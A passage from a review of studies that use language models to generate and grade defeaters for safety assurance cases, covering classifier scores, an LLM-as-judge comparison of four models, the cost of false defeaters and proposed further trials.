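If the last two figures are shares of the same total, the practitioners would have missed nearly a third of the defeaters without the model, and the model would have missed nearly a quarter without them. This is the best evidence so far that practitioners and the model work well together, but only eight practitioners took part, so the figures could easily change in a larger study. It is also unclear how much of the gain came from the model rather than from taking a second look. Graydon and Lehman suggest giving people a checklist of known kinds of defeater, which would be a useful comparison.

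In the newest trial, Rohlinger and colleagues tried to automate the next step, judging which generated defeaters are good. They trained classifiers on defeaters from the two industrial cases, mainly ones that the two reviewers had scored alike, and tested the classifiers on defeaters where the reviewers had disagreed about the "what" or the "why". They report an average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 0.84 out of a possible 1.

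That score is much less impressive than it looks, because it apparently counts a grade as correct if it matches either reviewer's. When compared with one reviewer at a time, the preferred classifier scored between 0.43 and 0.69. It also gave the top grade to at least 86% of the test defeaters on each measure, so it would filter out very few. The simplest classifier scored 0.86 on the CERN case, but its precision and recall match those of a program that gives every defeater the same grade. Engineers therefore still have to read the model's defeaters themselves.

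### Language models as reviewers

A language model can also review a whole assurance case. In *LLMs as Judges*, Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash on four published GSN cases. The cases covered an infusion pump, a car's lane management system, part of Baidu's Apollo self-driving system and an instant messaging server. Each model reviewed each case against four criteria from the GSN standard, with three kinds of prompt and five runs of each, for a total of 960 reviews. One researcher rated all the reviews from 1 (best) to 5 (worst), after agreeing on guidelines with a second researcher.

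The models did best when given step-by-step instructions and a sample review. DeepSeek-R1 then averaged 1.95 over all criteria and ratings, and GPT-4.1 averaged 2.19 (lower is better). With no instructions beyond a description of the criterion, the averages ranged from 2.92 to 3.59.

Two of the criteria roughly match the mechanical and open-ended parts of the search. "Well-formedness" covers structural errors, such as duplicate labels and goals with no support. "Argument criticism and defeat" covers whether the reasons are good enough and what might defeat them. The table gives the usefulness ratings for the condition with step-by-step instructions but no sample review.

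| Model | Well-formedness | Argument criticism and defeat |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.55 | 2.70 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.85 | 3.20 |
| GPT-4o | 2.15 | 3.45 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.20 | 3.55 |

All four models were more useful for checking the argument's structure than for criticising the argument, but their structural checks still contained mistakes. The infusion pump case has two goals labelled G3, one with support and one without, and Gemini reported that both lacked support. None of the models consistently found all the duplicate labels or all the undeveloped goals. A few lines of ordinary code would find every duplicate label, so a language model is the wrong tool for finding them.

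Some of the criticism was sensible enough for a reviewer to follow up. DeepSeek-R1 flagged that two goals in the Apollo case, one about design and one about operation, relied on the same testing logs, and it questioned whether the logs covered both. But the models also called documents inadequate when they had not been given them, which would not help developers who had the documents.

The models also disagreed about how good the cases were. Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement among several raters, ranged from −0.16 to 0.15, roughly what chance would produce. One model's score is therefore not a reliable measure of a case's quality. Yu and colleagues had no agreed list of the flaws in each case, so they could rate how good a review seemed but could not measure what share of the flaws it found.

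### What a false defeater costs

Viger argues that finding defeaters is a relatively safe use for language models. If an engineer asks whether a car's automatic braking is safe at night, a model might cite infrared sensors the car does not have as evidence that it is. An engineer who misses the mistake will have false confidence in the braking. A generated defeater is instead a question for the engineer to review, so a mistake in it creates false doubt, which leads to excessive caution.

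This is persuasive for a single defeater but less so for hundreds. GPT-4 produced an average of 19 defeaters per fragment in the industrial cases, and the developers did not confirm about 128 of the 171. At 15 minutes each, dismissing those would take 32 hours. A tired reviewer might start rejecting defeaters after a glance and discard a serious one. The problem gets worse if a team puts every suggestion directly into the argument graph, because under the 2024 propagation rules each open doubt blocks the claim it affects. Engineers should screen the suggestions first and briefly note why they rejected any that sounded plausible.

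Excessive caution can also be unsafe. If a false doubt about a car's radar led developers to make the brakes more sensitive, the car might stop suddenly in traffic for no reason.

The more serious danger is that people trust an incomplete list. In the practitioner study, a team that relied on the model alone would have missed the 23% of defeaters that only people found. Graydon and Lehman warn that automation may tempt people to take short cuts. They also note that supervising a model is a different task from doing the analysis, and that little is known about how well people do it. Yu and colleagues list overreliance on models as a risk too, along with the effort of filtering their reviews. A long list can increase the danger because it looks thorough. Developers could refute 150 generated defeaters and present the number to a regulator as proof of a careful search, even if the list omitted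 the most important defeater.

Viger proposes the method as a supplement to the manual search, and practitioners found it especially useful as a check after a first pass. That order makes sense because engineers who write down their own doubts before seeing the model's are less likely to let its list limit their thinking, and can also see what the model missed.

### What nobody has tested

None of these trials used a model released after spring 2025. Current models are much stronger and would probably find more of the known defeaters and invent fewer facts. A new trial could test this, but it would also need better cases. Researchers could take a realistic, unpublished case, have experts plant flaws in it, and measure how many each method finds and how long the reviewers take. At least one flaw should be a missed objective whose substitute evidence looks good but does not serve the objective's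 purpose.

Such a trial should also compare the search for defeaters with ordinary safety analysis. Graydon and Lehman note that some published defeaters, such as a power failure, are failure conditions or contribute to them. A competent hazard analysis should already include these, so finding them again takes more work and may add little. The search is more likely to be worthwhile for flaws in the argument itself, such as tests on the wrong version of the software.

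Nobody has tested whether recording defeaters makes systems safer, and this is the largest gap in the evidence. To make a system safer, someone has to find a real flaw, the developers have to change the system or restrict its use, and that change has to prevent failures. The trials cover only the first of these steps, and most of them measure the quality of the text. Practitioners added 32% of the model's suggestions to their assurance cases, but they may not have changed anything in the systems.

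A small experiment could follow the whole chain. Several teams would design a controller for the same simulated machine, with equal time and the same hazard analysis. Half the teams would also record and resolve each defeater they found, while the others would spend that time on additional testing. The researchers would then run all the controllers through conditions that no team had seen and count the dangerous failures.
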